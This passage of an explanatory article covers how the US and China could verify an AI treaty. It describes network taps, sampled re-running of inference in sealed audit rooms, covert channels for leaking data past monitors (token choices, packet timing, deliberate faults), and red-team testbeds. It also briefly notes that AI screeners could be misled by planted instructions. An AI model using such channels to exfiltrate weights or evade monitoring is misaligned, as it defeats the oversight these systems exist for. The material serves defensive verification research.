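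Weeks later, the inspectors choose hashes at random, and one of them covers the translation. China must supply the matching data to a sealed audit room inside its own data centre. The room contains at least three small groups of computers: one that China trusts, one that the United States trusts and one from a third party. Each group checks that the data produce the recorded hash, runs the model again on the customer's request and compares the new translation with the old one. It then applies the treaty's rules, for example by checking that the model is on the approved list. If all the groups agree, a very short result goes to both governments.

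If China cannot produce data that match a hash, it fails the check. If the data match but the new translation differs from the old one, China may have lied about the job or the equipment may have malfunctioned. If the computers disagree with one another, no result leaves the room and the two states investigate.

Re-running the work gives evidence that simpler measurements can't. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), for example, analyses how much hidden work a power meter could reveal, but it has to assume that the declared work really ran, because power readings alone can't confirm this.

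Inspectors need to re-run only a small sample of the work. If 3,000 random checks find nothing wrong, inspectors can be 95 per cent confident that less than about 0.1 per cent of the work broke the rules, however large the data centre is. In Cankaya's example, a fleet of 200,000 AI chips answers about 17 billion requests a day, so 0.1 per cent is still 17 million requests. Sampling is therefore much better at catching a large forbidden project than at catching a few dangerous requests.

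### Why each state can rely on its own processor

China does not have to trust the American tap, because it can see everything the tap sends. An optical splitter, which can be just two fused glass fibres, gives China a copy of the tap's output. China also has the original traffic, so it can calculate the hashes itself and compare. Each piece of data has only one correct hash, so a rigged tap cannot hide a message in the hash. Cankaya also wants the taps to sign their hashes. This would require a signature scheme that allows only one valid signature for each hash, or a tap could hide information in its signatures in the way Simmons discovered.

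The audit room compares results much as Aarne and Petrie's duplicate processors would inside a chip's enclosure, so neither state's computer can produce a false accusation or a false all-clear by itself. But Cankaya's separate machines could be added to existing data centres.

The Americans send their choice of hashes into the room over a one-way link. It has a laser only at the sending end and a light sensor only at the receiving end. China can also monitor the fibre for light travelling the wrong way.

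Engineers from both countries would need to inspect the splitters, one-way links and enclosures together. These parts contain no logic, so the engineers would have far less to examine than in a processor. If inspection under a microscope was not enough, they could swap a part at short notice and take it to a laboratory.

Re-running an AI model takes a lot of computing, but a state's trusted processor can still be simple because it can pass the heavy work to an ordinary AI chip that the state does not trust. The processor gives that chip the model and the customer's request, but not the translation that China recorded. It then compares the chip's translation with the recorded one. Without the recorded translation to copy, a rigged chip could produce a match only by doing the work correctly.

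The roles would be reversed in American data centres, where China would install its own taps and processors. China would then not have to rely on American hardware for evidence about American conduct, whereas it would if both countries installed the same classified module.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes a related system in which neither state trusts the other's hardware. Either state could re-run the work inside an enclosure that the other controls, or they could use a zero-knowledge proof instead. So far there is only a plan for a prototype.

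### What each state could keep classified

If China can check everything that enters and leaves an American processor, the United States could in principle keep the processor's design classified. Separate development would also improve security, because comparing answers does not help if all the computers have the same weakness. Cankaya therefore wants the computers to come from different suppliers and share as little code as possible.

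The United States could not classify what the processor is supposed to do. Chinese engineers would need to know how to calculate the hashes, how to format the results and which rules decide whether a job is allowed, because otherwise their own computer could not compute the correct answer. Any new screening program would have to be open to both states, so American inspectors could not use a secret test for forbidden work.

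The tap would also contain little worth hiding. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya calls for fixed circuits and no software that an attacker could alter, and suggests that the tap's logic could be simple enough to inspect physically. A classified design would be more useful for the processor in the audit room, which is more complicated and has to resist attack for years. If that design were classified, China's safety would depend entirely on the cables, walls and procedures around the processor.

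### Hidden signals in both directions

A rigged American device could send the correct hashes but vary their timing or the properties of the light. China would therefore pass the signal through its own repeater, which converts the light to electricity and back, then sends the hashes on at fixed times. Another splitter would return a copy of the repeater's output to the American device, so the Americans could tell if China had changed the hashes.

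The United States has the opposite worry, that China might run forbidden work and smuggle the results past the tap. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), published by Oxford's AI governance group, proposes a gateway that removes as many hidden signals as possible and hashes the data. The paper also estimates how much information could still get out of a data centre with 200,000 AI chips.

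| Where the information hides | Worst-case estimate | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of words in the model's answers | About 40 million bits a second | Re-run the work exactly |
| Number of packets sent in each 10-millisecond period | About 1,900 bits a second on one fast link | Fix the number of packets for each connection |
| Timing of faked hardware failures | About 1,000 bits a day | Look for unusual failure rates and add decoy failures |

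The order of the packets could carry much more hidden data than their number, so the gateway would set the order too. The largest leak is through the answers. A model usually chooses each word partly at random, and the re-run can differ slightly from the original, so inspectors have to accept some answers that do not match exactly. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this leaves room for about a tenth of a bit of hidden data in each token, the word or piece of a word that a model produces in one step. At full capacity, the data centre could leak a one-terabyte model in less than three days.

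Packets also carry numbers that must be unpredictable to protect connections from hijackers. If China or the United States chose these numbers alone, it could hide messages in them. Cankaya and colleagues propose that each state's device commit to a random number before either reveals its own. The gateway then combines the two bit by bit. Neither state can control the result, because each had to choose before seeing the other's number.

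Information could also leave without using the monitored cables, for example as radio waves or small changes in the current on a power line. Cankaya thinks that filters and jamming could keep such leaks below about a thousand bits a second, but that reducing them to zero is much harder. At that rate, it would take about 250 years to smuggle out a one-terabyte model. The audit room needs far stricter protection, because American computers there would handle Chinese model weights and customers' data. A thousand bits a second would be enough to steal a 256-bit encryption key in about a quarter of a second.

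### Deliberate faults

The American processor could also send a signal by giving a deliberately wrong answer, for example only when the Chinese model had a certain feature. The computers would then disagree, no result would leave the room, and Washington would learn from the missing result that the model had that feature.

Cankaya counts each such fault as a leak of one bit and suggests that the two states agree on a maximum number of faults. But a fault can reveal more than one bit if Washington knows which check failed. In a month with 1,000 checks, the choice of which one fails could encode any number from 1 to 1,000. That is about ten bits, as many as the Soviet missile counter would have needed to identify a silo. Reporting on the whole month at once would reduce the leak, but inspectors would learn of a real breach later.

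China could also use a fault to delay a report that it had broken the rules. The third party's computer would help show whose answer was wrong, but not whether the mistake was deliberate. To find that out, investigators would probably have to examine the faulty processor and its design. If the American processor was classified, Washington might be able to keep the design secret as long as everything worked, but in a serious dispute it would have to let investigators see it or leave China's suspicion unanswered.

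### Equipment in a rival's building

The American taps and processors would sit in Chinese buildings for years. Cankaya expects that cameras, sensors or guards will have to watch them for the foreseeable future, with tamper-evident seals only as an extra precaution. Someone left alone with an American processor might copy the classified design or alter the processor to approve forbidden work.

Cankaya warns that a state could practise its attacks on a copy of the system before trying them on the real one. Secrecy could help, because China would find it harder to build an accurate copy of a processor whose design it had never seen. But China would still have years to get hold of one of the processors, and the guards would have to prevent that every day.

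China would want to look inside the processor for a hidden transmitter. If the United States refused, the shielding around the audit room would have to stop any signal a transmitter could send. This is more realistic for the audit room, which might hold as few as three server racks, than for a whole data centre. But power has to pass through the shielding, and Cankaya lists supplying it securely and installing each state's equipment among the unsolved problems.

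As with warhead detectors, the United States probably could not take the processor home once it had handled secrets. The two states could destroy it together, which would protect both the Chinese data and the American design, but the United States could then never check in private whether China had altered it.

### What engineers had built in 2026

By April 2026, the Oxford-published design existed only as a software simulation. The simulation handled about 39 million bits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion, roughly 2,500 times as many. Other engineers have cleaned packet labels at full speed with modified network switches, so speed may not be the hardest problem. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. They acknowledge that the design still needs to be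 tested on real hardware and against attacks by specialists.

In late July 2026, Amodo was building its pilot and had reported no results. The pilot uses the taps on Amodo's rack of H200 chips and DiFR, a method for checking whether a model produced a given answer even if a re-run differs slightly. The pilot could test whether taps and re-running work together on real AI hardware.

Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project at a government-funded research institute. Lucid is adding its equipment to two servers with eight H100 chips each, which continue to do the institute's normal work. Lucid wants to verify where the chips are, what they are being used for and which model they have loaded. The institute's red team will try to fake power readings, smuggle data through the network and tamper with the hardware. Lucid hopes to use power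 readings to estimate the amount of computing to within 10 per cent, and to detect any unauthorised move of the chips.

The red team has more independence than the Clipper reviewers had, because Lucid does not see the team's test plan in advance and the rules for publication were to be settled before testing began. But the testbed relies partly on security features inside commercial chips to report which model is running. Accepting those reports means trusting the chip's maker, so the first version does not test Cankaya's central idea. Lucid calls the system "not a treaty-grade verification stack", and its published plan gives targets but no test results.

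Lucid also reports that Amodo thought the algorithms for re-running work had advanced well, but that the security of the computers that would do it and ways to make sure taps had been installed properly were not on track. Nobody had started attacking re-running systems to find their weaknesses. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), which summarises a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, similarly concludes that many of the methods were not ready for large-scale use.

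Much of the evidence for Cankaya's architecture comes from its designer, who also led the work on the gateway and on exact re-running. A better test would be for an outside team to build a small version with processors from two separate suppliers.

### Getting the same answer twice

The comparison works only if honest computers produce the same answer, but AI chips round their numbers, so the order of a calculation can change the result. Suppose a chip keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, then does the same with the second 0.4 and gets 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds that to 101. In a language model, such a difference can occasionally change which word the model picks, and the rest of the translation may then change too.

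*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) argues that these differences are usually predictable. The inspected state has to record the type of chip, the exact model, the software versions, how it divided the work between chips and how many requests it processed together. With this information, Cankaya exactly reproduced the outputs of several types of Nvidia chip in software, without identical hardware. The method fails if the original program lets parts of a calculation finish in an uncontrolled order, so operators would have to avoid such programs.

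This could close most of the largest leak in the table. However, the demonstration used a small model with four billion parameters, and Cankaya had not tried to make the software fast. Cankaya and colleagues note that the Chinese company DeepSeek has published software that produces repeatable results for a leading model, reportedly with little loss of speed. An inspected state might therefore accept the requirement without giving up much performance.

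Training is harder to check than answering requests. Chips that train a model together exchange enormous amounts of data, so inspectors must either treat the whole group as one sealed unit or tap its much faster internal links. The AViD participants thought better evidence about training was a subject for future research.

### Cost and hidden data centres

Cankaya thinks governments and companies would accept the system only if it cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitored, and preferably less than 1 per cent. These figures are targets rather than measured costs. The optical parts are cheap and unlikely to be the main expense. Inspectors would also need guards, shielding and computers for re-running work, and operators would have to store huge amounts of traffic.

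Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the audit room, which would remove the danger of American computers handling Chinese secrets there. Cankaya uses figures from an existing system, zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on one AI chip to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. Proving every request would be too slow, but 100 chips, or 0.05 per cent of the example fleet, could make about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them passed, inspectors could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of requests broke the rules. A model 100 times as large might need ten times as many chips for the same number of proofs. Existing proofs also use whole-number arithmetic, which does not exactly reproduce an AI chip's rounding.

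None of this equipment can monitor a data centre that inspectors do not know about. Cankaya and colleagues leave hidden sites out of their design. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking AI chips from the factory instead of searching for secret buildings, because only a few companies make the chips and a state could spread forbidden training across many small sites. The chip smuggling that prompted the US Chip Security Act suggests that tracking would also be difficult. Stricter checks at declared sites would give a cheating state more reason to use smuggled chips elsewhere.

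### Telling a fault from cheating

Cankaya assumes that both states want to avoid being caught. Even imperfect checks would then deter a state from cheating, as long as the likely consequences of being caught outweighed the expected gain. This works only if the other state can tell when a failed check means cheating. A check could fail because of a forbidden job, a software bug or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory, and the result would look the same.

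If inspectors made a million checks a day and one in 100,000 failed by accident, they would have about ten false alarms every day. A cheating state could hide a real breach among them and blame the equipment. If the inspecting state treated every alarm as a breach, the agreement would soon collapse. Engineers would therefore have to measure how often honest equipment fails before the treaty took effect.

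Rules that require judgement, such as deciding whether an answer helped someone plan a cyberattack, would cause more disputes than rules a computer can check exactly, such as whether a model is on an approved list. Cankaya suggests that AI systems could do the screening that requires judgement, but they would make mistakes, and the text they read might contain instructions meant to mislead them.

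Cankaya wants the two governments to agree in advance on the steps to take when a check fails, but does not say what those steps should be. The inspected state might first have to supply its maintenance records, then let the computers examine more of its data, and finally admit investigators to the site. The governments would also have to decide what happens if the suspect device is the inspecting state's own classified processor.
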